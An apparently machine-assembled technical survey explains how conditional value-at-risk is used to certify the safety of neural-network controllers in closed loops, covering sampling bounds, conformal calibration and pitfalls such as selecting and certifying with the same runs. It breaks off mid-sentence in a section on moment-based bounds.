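# Risk-averse safety certification of learned controllers in closed-loop systems

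## Learned controllers, safety margins and conditional value-at-risk

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. Researchers have trained such networks to drive model racing cars, guide underwater vehicles along pipelines and issue turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. The network receives the machine's state, outputs an action, and then receives the new state that this action helped produce. Control engineers call the machine, or the equations that represent it, the plant. The plant and the controller form a closed loop because each one's output is the other's input.

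Certifying a closed loop means giving a proof or a statistical bound, under stated assumptions, that the loop meets a safety requirement. The certificate is a mathematical result, not a regulator's approval. Risk-averse certification bounds the average severity of the worst fraction of outcomes. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which robotics adopted from finance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision switched its market risk guidelines to CVaR in 2014, as Majumdar and Pavone note in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017).

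### The loop, and why the network alone is not enough

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, worked with an F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car, in a hallway with right-angle turns. A laser scanner measures the distances to the walls, and a neural network turns the measurements into driving commands. The team trained several such networks in a simulator by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. In discrete time steps, the loop is

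x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t)), w(t)).

Here x(t) is the car's state at step t (its position, heading and speed), u is the network, w(t) is a disturbance such as a slippery patch of floor, and f represents the equations of motion. The formula leaves out the sensor, but the racing car's network receives a noisy reading y(t) = g(x(t), v(t)) instead of the state. The number of steps a guarantee covers is called its horizon.

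The loop is hard to analyse because the control input u appears inside the dynamics f. A slightly wrong steering command does little harm in one step, but it puts the car in a different position, perhaps one that was rare in training, and the controller has to choose its next command from there.

Much of the research on verifying neural networks studies the network by itself, checking whether every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how inadequate this can be. Its designers computed a very large table of advisories, which a set of neural networks compressed by a factor of 1,000. Once a second, a network outputs one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn of 3 degrees per second. Researchers have repeatedly checked these networks for properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead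 and closing, the output is a turn".

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the networks in closed loop with a model of the two aircraft. They used generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search still found near mid-air collisions (less than 500 feet of horizontal distance at the same altitude), usually in under a minute of computing. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's line of flight, and the advisories turned it back into the intruder's path. Checking single outputs cannot catch this, because whether a turn is right depends on how the aircraft responds to it and on what the network commands a second later.

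Random simulation could easily have missed these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude and found an average of about 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so nearly every batch had no collisions. In all the equal-altitude collisions found by random sampling, the own aircraft was flying slower than about 452 feet per second, while the systematic search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

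### What is random in a run

The starting state usually varies from run to run because, for example, the car is not placed in exactly the same spot each time. Noise affects both the plant and the sensor readings during the run. Some controllers are also random themselves.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights. Bayesian training starts with a prior distribution and updates it on data to produce a posterior, which stays wide where the data do not determine the weights. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) distinguishes this uncertainty, which comes from limited data, from the randomness that remains in the state even when the true probabilities are known. A BNN used as a controller runs with randomly drawn weights, so the same state can lead to different actions, and a proof for one fixed network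 does not apply to the BNN.

The initial state, the noise and the controller's weights are drawn at random, and together they determine the run. Any score an engineer gives the run is therefore a random variable, and certification consists of establishing what one can about it.

### Safety margin and loss

The score for a run is its safety margin, which is the smallest signed distance from the state to the unsafe set at any step. This distance is positive when the state is outside the unsafe set, and when the state is inside, it is minus the distance back out. If a car gets no closer than 1 metre to a wall during a run, the margin is 1 metre. If the designer requires a clearance of 0.2 metres from the walls, the same run has a margin of 0.8 metres. The loss Z is minus the margin, so Z > 0 means a violation.

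A safety margin gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that if a run has a margin of 1 metre, every other run that stays less than 1 metre away from it at every step is also safe. Margins measured in a simulator therefore partly carry over to a machine that behaves a little differently. However, a margin depends only on the closest point to the limit, so a car that touches the limit once gets the same score as a car that drives along it for a minute.

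### What a certificate can claim

The strongest claim is that Z ≤ 0 in every admitted case. This requires no probabilities, but one must specify the sets of admitted cases exactly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a neural feedback system by its initial states, admissible perturbations, dynamics, controller, time step, horizon and the unsafe states at each step, which is a reasonable list of what to specify. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) frames the verification of learned robot policies in the same way, requiring the controller to generate trajectories that satisfy the specification from every initial state in a set.

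Verification tools cannot check infinitely many starting states one by one, so they compute how whole sets of states evolve through the loop. Computing the exact set of reachable states is usually infeasible too, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually others. The loop is safe if this set does not overlap the unsafe set. If the two overlap, the loop may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too large, so an apparent counterexample may not correspond to any real run. The excess also tends to grow, because each step starts from a set already enlarged by earlier steps.

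A verification method is sound if it declares a system safe only when its model of that system permits no unsafe behavior. The guarantee covers only the model. Bak and Tran, for example, round the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, and prove that the rounded system is safe if their algorithm returns "safe" everywhere. They note that this does not guarantee the safety of the original system, which has no rounding. Falsification is a weaker method that searches for one run that violates the requirement. It needs fewer assumptions and handles larger systems, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the system is safe.

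Requiring safety in every case can also be too strict. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Gaussian noise, for example, has no upper bound, so for almost any real plant some sufficiently large disturbance leads to a violation. Engineers then either truncate the noise at some value and certify safety only for disturbances up to that value, or use probabilistic guarantees.

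A probability claim has the form P(Z > 0) ≤ p, and a requirement of this form is usually called a chance constraint. In earlier simulations of ACAS Xu with bounded errors in sensing and control, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 10,000. Such a number is easy to understand and compare, but it is an average over encounters. Evaluations of collision-avoidance systems often compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well on that comparison and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

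A tail-risk claim limits the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, so it reflects how severe the violations are. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) place tail-risk measures between worst-case analysis and analysis by averages or probabilities. Worst-case analysis can be so cautious that a rescue robot finds no path through the rubble, while averages and probabilities can miss harmful but unlikely events.

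### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Fix a tail fraction α, say 0.1 for the worst tenth of cases. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest loss level that the loop exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }.

VaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 holds exactly when P(Z > 0) ≤ α, so a limit on VaR is a chance constraint. Like any chance constraint, it ignores how large the costs beyond the threshold are. In a deliberately absurd example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second, even though it has a 0.2 probability of costing ten billion.

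CVaR_α(Z) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that one can compute it by a minimisation over a single number t:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + E[(Z − t)+] / α },

where (Z − t)+ is Z − t if that is positive and 0 otherwise. (They write β for 1 − α, as do Cleaveland and colleagues.) The formula looks odd at first but has a simple mechanism. Raise t by a small amount. The first term grows by that amount, and the second shrinks by P(Z > t)/α times that amount. So the total falls as long as more than a fraction α of cases lie above t, and stops falling once no more than α do. That point is the VaR, and the value of the expression there is the VaR plus the average excess over it, scaled up by 1/α.

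The expression is convex in t, so a numerical search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global, and there is no need to find the VaR first. Because CVaR is the minimum of the expression over t, any value of t gives an upper bound on CVaR. A certificate needs only an upper bound, so it remains valid even if a poorly chosen t makes the bound loose.

If CVaR_α(Z) ≤ 0, then the probability of failure, P(Z > 0), is at most α. Putting t = VaR_α(Z) into the formula shows that CVaR_α(Z) equals VaR_α(Z) plus a nonnegative term, so VaR_α(Z) ≤ CVaR_α(Z) ≤ 0, and the bound follows from the definition of VaR. The converse is false, because a loop can violate its requirement in fewer than a fraction α of runs and still have a positive CVaR.

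### Ten runs

The second machine that Cleaveland and colleagues studied, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and scans it with sonar, suits an example better than a car between walls, because straying 3 metres really is worse than straying half a metre. Suppose that such a vehicle must stay inside a corridor beside the pipe, and that ten equally likely runs make up everything that can happen. Their losses, in metres, are

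−1.2, −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, +0.5.

In nine of ten runs, the vehicle stays inside the corridor, and in the tenth it leaves by half a metre. In a second set of runs, the first nine are the same, but the vehicle leaves the corridor by 3 metres in the tenth.

| Measure | Worst run +0.5 | Worst run +3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | −0.63 | −0.38 |
| Share of runs in violation | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
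| VaR, α = 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | +0.2 | +1.45 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | −0.15 | +0.475 |

The failure rate and the VaR do not change. The mean rises but stays well below zero. CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the two worst runs, and it rises from (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2 to (3.0 − 0.1)/2 = 1.45. The formula also gives the initial value of 0.2. With t = −0.4, two runs exceed t, by 0.3 and 0.9, so the mean excess over all ten runs is 0.12, and the CVaR is −0.4 + 0.12/0.2 = 0.2. Setting t = 0 would give 0.25, a valid but looser upper bound.

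At α = 0.4 the original loop passes the test CVaR ≤ 0, although one run in ten leaves the corridor. The average at that level includes runs that stayed inside, including those at −0.4 and −0.6, and together they outweigh the violation. The smallest α at which this loop passes is 0.3, where the three worst losses sum to exactly zero. A certificate based on CVaR alone would therefore bound the failure probability at 30%, while the true probability is 10%. With the 3-metre excursion, the loop passes only from about α = 0.64. The bound is loose because CVaR also depends on the severity of violations.

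CVaR is often described as the mean loss given that the loss is at least the VaR, a shorthand that Akella and colleagues also mention. This is exact for continuous distributions but can be wrong for a finite list of runs. Here it would average the three runs with losses of −0.4 or more and return 0 instead of +0.2. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist state in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* that, in general, CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. At α = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half runs, so the run at −0.4 counts half and CVaR is (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2)/2.5 = 0.08. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the basic properties of CVaR for losses that come from scenarios and finite samples.

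### Properties that certification proofs rely on

CVaR is monotone, meaning that if one loss is no larger than another in every outcome, its CVaR is no larger either. Some popular risk measures lack this property. Majumdar and Pavone show this for mean plus variance with two controllers and four equally likely outcomes. The first controller has losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and scores 3.75, while the second has losses 2, 2, 3, 4 and scores about 3.44. The measure therefore favours the second controller, although its loss is never smaller and is larger in one outcome. In certification, monotonicity lets one replace a loss that is hard to compute with a simpler upper bound, because the CVaR of the bound is at least as large as that of the original loss.

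CVaR is also translation invariant, which means adding a fixed amount c to every loss adds c to the CVaR. Cleaveland and colleagues combine this property with monotonicity to show that if every real run stays within a distance Δ of the corresponding model run, the real CVaR is at most the model's CVaR plus Δ.

CVaR is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of a sum of losses is at most the sum of their CVaRs, so one can bound each source of loss separately and add the bounds. VaR is not subadditive in general. Suppose that two independent faults each add a loss of 1 with probability 0.08 and no loss otherwise. At α = 0.1, each fault has a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 0.15, so the VaR of the total is 1. The CVaR is 0.8 for each fault and about 1.06 for the total, which is below the sum of 1.6.

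A measure with these properties that also scales with the units of the loss (doubling every loss doubles the risk) is a coherent risk measure. Akella and colleagues explain that every such measure equals the largest mean loss over some set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as originally assumed. In the ten-run example with α = 0.2, the weight of a run may grow from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The worst reweighting puts half the weight on +0.5 and half on −0.1, so the mean is again +0.2. A limit on CVaR at α = 0.2 therefore limits the mean loss even if the assumed probabilities of some outcomes are too low by a factor of up to five. When the true distribution is unknown, one can also require the bound to hold for every assumed distribution in a family called an ambiguity set. *Distributionally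 Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) applies a CVaR bound of this kind to a linear plant with a small neural controller.

### Choosing α, and when a probability limit is enough

As α goes to 1, CVaR approaches the mean, and as α goes to 0, it approaches the worst case. Choosing α between these limits is partly a value judgement. Certifying CVaR ≤ 0 at α = 0.2 means accepting any failure rate below 20%, as long as the violations are mild enough for the near misses in the tail to offset them. Anyone who finds this offsetting unacceptable needs a smaller α. According to Rockafellar and Uryasev, the common levels in finance correspond to α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. For a machine that may hurt people, even α = 0.01 can allow far too many failures.

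Smaller values of α require more data. At α = 0.01, only about one simulated run in a hundred falls in the tail, so the tail average is estimated from few observations. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) derives bounds on CVaR and on the failure probability that account for a finite number of runs. Here α applies to the loss of a whole run. Limiting CVaR at every time step is a different requirement, in which α has a different meaning.

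Using CVaR is not worth the trouble for some control loops. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that chance constraints suit events that either happen or do not, such as collisions. If every violation is equally bad, the loss should be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. When the failure probability p is no larger than α, the CVaR of that loss is p/α, which gives no information beyond p.

Using distance as the loss can then favour the less safe controller. Suppose that any contact with the wall destroys the racing car. Controller A hits the wall in one run out of ten, and the simulator, which lets the car carry on through the wall, records a loss of +3.0 for that run. The other nine losses are those of the underwater vehicle above. Controller B hits the wall in two runs out of ten, each time with a loss of +0.1. At α = 0.2, CVaR is 1.45 for A and 0.1 for B, so it favours B, which destroys twice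 as many cars. If some crashes are worse than others, the loss should measure what makes them worse, such as the speed at impact, rather than how far the simulated car sinks into the wall.

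## Bounding CVaR from simulated runs

The most direct way to bound the CVaR of a chosen loss is to simulate the closed loop many times. Each run draws new values for all the random quantities, continues to the end of the horizon and yields one loss. After N independent runs, the engineer averages the worst fraction α of the losses and adds a correction, because this average may fall below the true CVaR by chance.

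The plain tail average is too optimistic to serve as a bound. It is the minimum of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula over t for the given sample, so on average it underestimates the true CVaR. The corrected bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, an engineer who repeated the procedure many times with fresh runs would get an invalid bound at most one time in twenty.

Vincent and colleagues use the simulator only to generate random outcomes, so they need no equations of motion, and the number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, the size of the network or the length of the horizon. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) use simulation to estimate CVaR for a model with 17 billion states. Their tool averages the lowest 30% of outcomes rather than the highest. With 100 simulations, it gave an estimate of 8.90 and a confidence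 interval from 4.56 to 10.14. With 1,000 simulations, the interval narrowed to between 7.28 and 9.21.

The method assumes that the runs are independent draws from one distribution and that the simulator reproduces the randomness of the real machine. If the second assumption fails, the bound holds only for the simulated loop.

### From a confidence band to a bound on the tail

Let F(z) be the probability that the loss is at most z, and let F̂(z) be the share of the N runs with a loss of at most z. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far apart these two curves can be. For δ ≤ 0.5, with probability at least 1 − δ,

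F(z) ≥ F̂(z) − ε for every z at once, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

Suppose also that no loss can exceed a known limit b. The worst distribution that the band allows is the distribution of observed losses with a share ε of the probability moved from the smallest losses to b. Every quantile of this distribution is at least as large as the corresponding quantile of the true loss. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so the CVaR of this distribution is an upper bound on the true CVaR.

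To write it out, sort the losses as Z(1) ≤ … ≤ Z(N), and let k be the smallest index with k/N ≥ 1 − α + ε. Then

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ (1/α) · [ ε·b + (k/N − 1 + α − ε)·Z(k) + (Z(k+1) + … + Z(N))/N ].

Of the worst fraction α, the bound places a share ε at the limit b and fills the remaining α − ε with the largest observed losses. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) proved an equivalent form of the bound in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, and Vincent and colleagues gave the simpler form above.

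The upper limit b is needed because no finite sample can bound CVaR without some assumption about the tail. As Vincent and colleagues explain, an adversary could always assign a small probability to a loss so large that the runs would probably miss it and the CVaR would still exceed any claimed bound. A lower limit is unnecessary. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects a passage in the 2019 paper that reversed these requirements. If the loss has no physical limit, the engineer can clip it at b, but the certificate then covers the clipped loss, which counts every larger violation as a violation of size b.

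The number of runs needed depends heavily on b. Suppose that 1,000 runs of the underwater vehicle produce the ten losses of the earlier example in equal numbers, from −1.2 to +0.5 metres, and that the vehicle cannot stray more than 3 metres from its corridor, so b = 3. At α = 0.4 the tail average is −0.15, which passes the test CVaR ≤ 0. But with δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.039, and moving that share of the runs from a loss of −0.6 to 3 raises the bound to about +0.20. With the same mix of losses, the vehicle would need about 5,400 runs to pass, or about 1,070 if it could not stray more than 1 metre.

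The same band also shows that VaR_α(Z) is at most Z(k), with k as above, and this bound does not depend on b. Budde and colleagues point out that because the band holds for all z at once, a single set of runs bounds VaR and CVaR at every α without any loss of confidence. An engineer may therefore choose α for a DKW bound after seeing the losses, although a safety requirement chosen that way is hard to defend.

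For VaR at one α fixed in advance, Vincent and colleagues get a tighter bound by picking the index k directly from the binomial distribution of the number of runs with a loss below the VaR. With 1,000 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their bound is the 916th smallest loss, while the DKW band gives the 939th. The version in Cleaveland and colleagues, which has a larger correction term, gives the 995th. All three bounds are valid, but the last is close to the worst loss in the sample.

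The CVaR formula printed by Cleaveland and colleagues mixes two conventions. In their definition of CVaR, a risk level β of 0.8 means the worst fifth of runs, but their bound is correct only if β is the tail fraction. An engineer who wants the worst fifth and enters 0.8 gets a bound on the average over the worst 80% of runs. For the ten runs of the underwater vehicle, that average is −0.5 before any correction, while the CVaR at α = 0.2 is +0.2, so a loop that fails the test would appear to pass it easily. Entering the tail fraction α in place of β fixes the formula.

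### How many runs a certificate takes

The bound replaces a share ε of the tail with b, so it exceeds the plain tail average by at most ε/α when the losses lie in a range of width 1. For N = 50,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this correction is about 0.055. Halving it takes four times as many runs. Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds with only 100 runs, at α = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, where the correction can reach 30% of the range. On a simulated swimming robot, they found the CVaR bound somewhat loose but the bounds on VaR and failure probability quite tight.

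If ε is at least α, every value in the tail equals the limit b, so the bound is also b. The bound is therefore informative only with more than ln(1/δ)/(2α²) runs.

Bounding a failure probability takes far fewer runs than bounding CVaR. If the loop fails with probability p, the chance that N runs are all safe is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 0.05 at about N = 3/p, so 3/p runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most p. The table compares the two at δ = 0.05, for losses in a range of width 1.

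| α, or p | Runs before the CVaR bound is informative | Runs for a CVaR correction of at most 0.05 | Failure-free runs to bound p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 60,000 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 6 million | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 million | 600 million | 2,995 |

If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The bound is the largest failure probability at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would still occur with probability at least δ. One failure in N runs raises the bound from about 3/N to about 4.7/N. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this method for black-box learned policies and warns against the usual normal approximation, which is unreliable for failure probabilities near zero. When no runs fail, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the controller never fails.

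These numbers are far from the strictest requirements, such as those in aviation. Under American and European guidance, a catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. If each run simulates one flight hour, bounding the failure probability at that level takes 3 billion failure-free runs. This would take about twelve days on 10,000 processors that each simulate flight at a thousand times real speed. Passing a test of CVaR ≤ 0 implies the same failure rate only at α = 10⁻⁹. At that level, the DKW bound becomes informative after 1.5 × 10¹⁸ runs, which would take about 17 million years on the same machines. Even the twelve-day result would be of little use unless the simulator modeled such rare events accurately.

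### Sharper bounds and their assumptions

Much of this looseness comes from the DKW band rather than from CVaR. The band has the same width everywhere, but a sample determines the ends of a distribution much more precisely than its middle. If N runs contain no failure, the failure probability is at most ln(1/δ)/N. In the worst case, every failure has loss b, so CVaR_α(Z) is at most b·ln(1/δ)/(αN). With b = 1, N = 50,000 and α = 0.1, that is 0.0006, about a ninetieth of the DKW correction. However, this bound does not use the margins of the safe runs, so it can show that CVaR is at most a tiny positive number but never that it is negative.

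*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also describes the DKW band as too conservative near the ends of the distribution and considers a band based on the Berk–Jones statistic as an alternative. Both bands remain conservative for CVaR because they bound every quantile, including those that don't affect CVaR.

An older bound by Brown has a correction that grows like 1/√α instead of 1/α, which is a large advantage when α is small. It requires a continuous loss with known upper and lower limits. Thomas and Learned-Miller found their own bound significantly tighter in most of their experiments, but neither bound is better in every case. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound for losses between 0 and 1. Its correction contains the CVaR itself where earlier bounds contain the full range of the loss, so it shrinks when the tail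 risk is low. An engineer can exploit this by giving every safe run a loss of 0, but the loss then doesn't measure how safe each run was.

Low variance also tightens the bound. For any t chosen before the runs, the mean of t + (Z − t)+/α is at least the CVaR, so an upper bound on that mean is also an upper bound on the CVaR. The empirical Bernstein inequality bounds a mean using the variance observed in the sample. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a version that holds for m candidate settings at once and replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2m/δ), so trying many values of t loosens the bound only slightly. For example, with 50,000 runs, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100 candidate values of t, the correction is about 0.011 instead of 0.055 if (Z − t)+ has a standard deviation of at most 0.04 for each t.

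This gain needs a large sample. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several bounds on the mean return of simulated running and walking robots. The empirical Bernstein bound tended to be tightest with many runs, and the DKW bound was often the best with few.

Other methods replace the limit b or change how the runs arise:

- *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers unbounded losses whose tails are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, that is, no heavier than those of a Gaussian or exponential distribution with known parameters. The runs themselves can hardly confirm this for losses they never reached.
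- Importance sampling simulates a modified distribution in which severe losses are common, then weights each run by the ratio of its original to its modified probability. It can save orders of magnitude, but the engineer must be able to compute these ratios, and a finite-sample guarantee also requires control of their size. If the modified distribution misses a way of failing, the estimate can look precise and still be far too low.
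- *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) draws samples from a substitute distribution, such as a cheaper simulator could provide, and adds the largest gap between the two distribution functions to ε. At α = 0.01, a gap of just 0.01 already makes the bound uninformative.
- Extreme-value methods fit a standard curve, usually a generalised Pareto distribution, to the losses above a high threshold and extrapolate. They can estimate a CVaR at an α smaller than 1/N. They assume that the tail beyond the data continues the fitted shape, which a controller with a rare, separate failure mode would violate.

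Tangri and Calliess (2026, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*) found that in reinforcement learning, both failure counts and CVaR estimates become unstable as the permitted failure probability shrinks. They instead chose a more conservative bound based on the mean and variance of the loss, because these use every run rather than only the few in the tail.

### Conformal calibration of tail risk

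Conformal methods give a different guarantee with a much smaller correction. They use past cases, called calibration data, to adjust a decision rule or prediction so that it is reliable for the next case. They require only exchangeability, which is weaker than independence and means that the calibration cases and the next case would be equally probable in any order. Independent runs of a fixed loop are exchangeable, but successive moments of one run generally are not, nor are runs from before and after the floor became slippery.

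Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extended conformal risk control from average losses to CVaR. Their decision rule has a setting λ that makes it more or less aggressive. They fix t and replace each calibration loss L with t + (L − t)+/α. They then average the N results and one extra term, which stands in for the unknown next case and is computed from the largest possible loss. They use the largest λ that keeps this average within the target. For losses between 0 and 1, with α = 0.1 and N = 50,000, the extra term adds at most 0.0002 to the average.

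The correction is so small because the guarantee is weaker than a confidence bound. It limits the CVaR of the next loss, taken over the randomness of both the calibration data and the next case. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a setting whose own CVaR exceeds the target, and the theorem gives no confidence level for the setting the engineer deploys.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts the next day's prices, an optimiser plans the trades, and λ scales the plan between no trading and full trading. They used tail fractions α of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, loss targets of 2, 5 and 10, and ten random splits of the data. Average CVaR on the test data was below the target in every setting, sometimes well below it. For a target of 10 at α = 0.01, it was 6.6. Training the network with the risk limit raised average profit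 by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with applying the limit only after training.

A safety engineer would worry about this experiment's loss limit and its random data split. The upper limit on the loss, 100λ, came from the largest losses in the training and validation data, so it isn't known to hold for other data. Random splitting helps make calibration and test days exchangeable, but an operator has to calibrate on the past and trade in the future. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) drops the exchangeability assumption and adjusts the rule online.

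The theorem also requires each loss to change in only one direction as λ increases. For CVaR, that direction can differ between losses, so some may rise while others fall. Scaling a fixed trading plan meets this requirement. A speed setting on the racing car might not, because changing the speed changes the car's position at each corner, and the network reacts to that position. For such a setting, the engineer can test a finite list of values with a bound that covers all of them.

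#### Clearance certificates for driving

In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) calibrated a planner's predictions of how much room a car will have. They took one planning decision from each of 300 recorded driving sessions in the nuPlan benchmark, with 100 sessions each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. For each decision, an existing planner, PDM-Closed, proposed 15 trajectories for the next four seconds. A fixed rule then selected one, using predictions of how nearby road users would move.

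For each of 150 calibration sessions, the prediction error is the predicted clearance minus the clearance the trajectory would have had given what the other road users actually did. The correction is the 136th smallest of these errors. Subtracting it from the predicted clearance in a new session gives a lower bound on the actual clearance that holds with probability at least 90%. If the bound is zero or more, the trajectory receives a certificate.

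Chang and Ahmed compared two ways of predicting clearance. The nominal method uses a single predicted future. The CVaR method samples many futures and averages the clearance over the worst 10% or 30% of them. The results below are for the other 150 sessions, with CVaR computed over the worst 10%.

| | Nominal, 90% target | CVaR, 90% target | Nominal, 95% target | CVaR, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
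| Correction | 1.43 m | 0.03 m | 3.66 m | 0.24 m |
| Trajectories certified | 68.7% | 87.3% | 40.7% | 84.0% |
| Sessions in which the bound held | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

The conformal step subtracts the same correction in every session, so a few badly optimistic predictions cause it to subtract 1.43 metres from the prediction for every trajectory. CVaR lowers the prediction mainly where the sampled futures include a dangerous one, so little correction is needed afterwards. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, on 50 sessions, the nominal correction ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore, where a few large errors determined it. The CVaR correction stayed between 0.02 and 0.24 metres.

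Using CVaR makes these certificates more useful, but the certificates limit only the probability that a trajectory is both certified and short of the required clearance. They do not bound CVaR, because a shortfall could be a centimetre or a head-on collision. They also do not limit the share of certified trajectories that are unsafe, so if a planner certified very few trajectories, most of those could be unsafe. In the test, three of the 150 sessions had a false certificate with CVaR at the 90% target, and one did with the nominal method.

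Exchangeability here applies to whole sessions, so the new session must come from the same mix of cities and traffic as the calibration sessions. Consecutive decisions within a session are not exchangeable, so Chang and Ahmed score each session by its largest error, which allows several decisions per session. They also fix the procedure, including the selection rule, before calibration.

The study does not provide a closed-loop certificate, because the recorded road users could not react to the chosen trajectory and the car did not replan. Chang and Ahmed also ran a related selection rule in closed loop in 50 scenarios, where the mean minimum clearance was 1.238 metres, compared with 1.223 metres for the original planner. They treat this difference as descriptive and claim no guarantee for it. A closed-loop certificate would need calibration on complete runs of the fixed driving policy, with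 one score per run.

### Selecting and certifying with the same runs

All of these guarantees can fail if the same runs are used both to choose a controller and to certify it. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical controllers, each with its own batch of runs and its own bound. Because the controllers are identical, choosing the one with the lowest bound only selects the luckiest batch. If each bound is valid with probability 0.95, the lowest is valid only if all 100 are, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

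They demonstrated the effect on a simulated robot hand turning an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each of 20 candidate plans 30 times and selected the plan with the lowest bound on VaR at α = 0.3. Over 500 repetitions, the selected plan's bound held less than the intended 80% of the time. It met the target once they tightened the individual bounds.

With m candidates and independent batches, the tightened error rate for each bound is 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). If the candidates share random seeds, the batches are no longer independent, and the rate is δ/m, which is nearly the same. Tightening the rate enlarges the DKW correction only modestly, because the correction depends on δ through a logarithm. At δ = 0.05, the correction becomes 1.6 times as large for 100 candidates and 2.4 times as large for a million. Cleaveland and colleagues also discuss choosing the least risky of several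 controllers, and Vincent and colleagues criticise them for omitting this adjustment.

Counting candidates does not work for training, because training searches a continuous space of weights and may adapt to every run it uses. The usual solution is to finish training, fix the controller and draw new runs for the certificate. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) certifies a learned controller's performance on starting states drawn independently of training and model selection. Yeh and colleagues likewise use a fresh calibration set after training. Drawing new runs in a simulator takes only computing time, and a single controller chosen beforehand needs no adjustment to δ.

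Testing on fresh runs is not enough if the engineer keeps retraining until a controller passes, because even an unsafe controller passes each test with a probability of up to δ. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) fixes the maximum number of attempts in advance, tests each candidate on a new validation set and divides the permitted error among the attempts. An engineer who adds runs to a failing test until the bound drops below zero has the same problem and must account for every check of the bound.

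## Bounding CVaR when only the mean and covariance are known

The sampling bounds on CVaR need an upper limit on the loss. A known mean and variance can replace that limit because they restrict how much probability can lie far from the mean. Worst-case CVaR is the largest CVaR over all distributions of the state with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. These distributions form a moment ambiguity set, which contains heavy-tailed distributions as well as the Gaussian.

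For a single loss Z with mean m and standard deviation s, the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives

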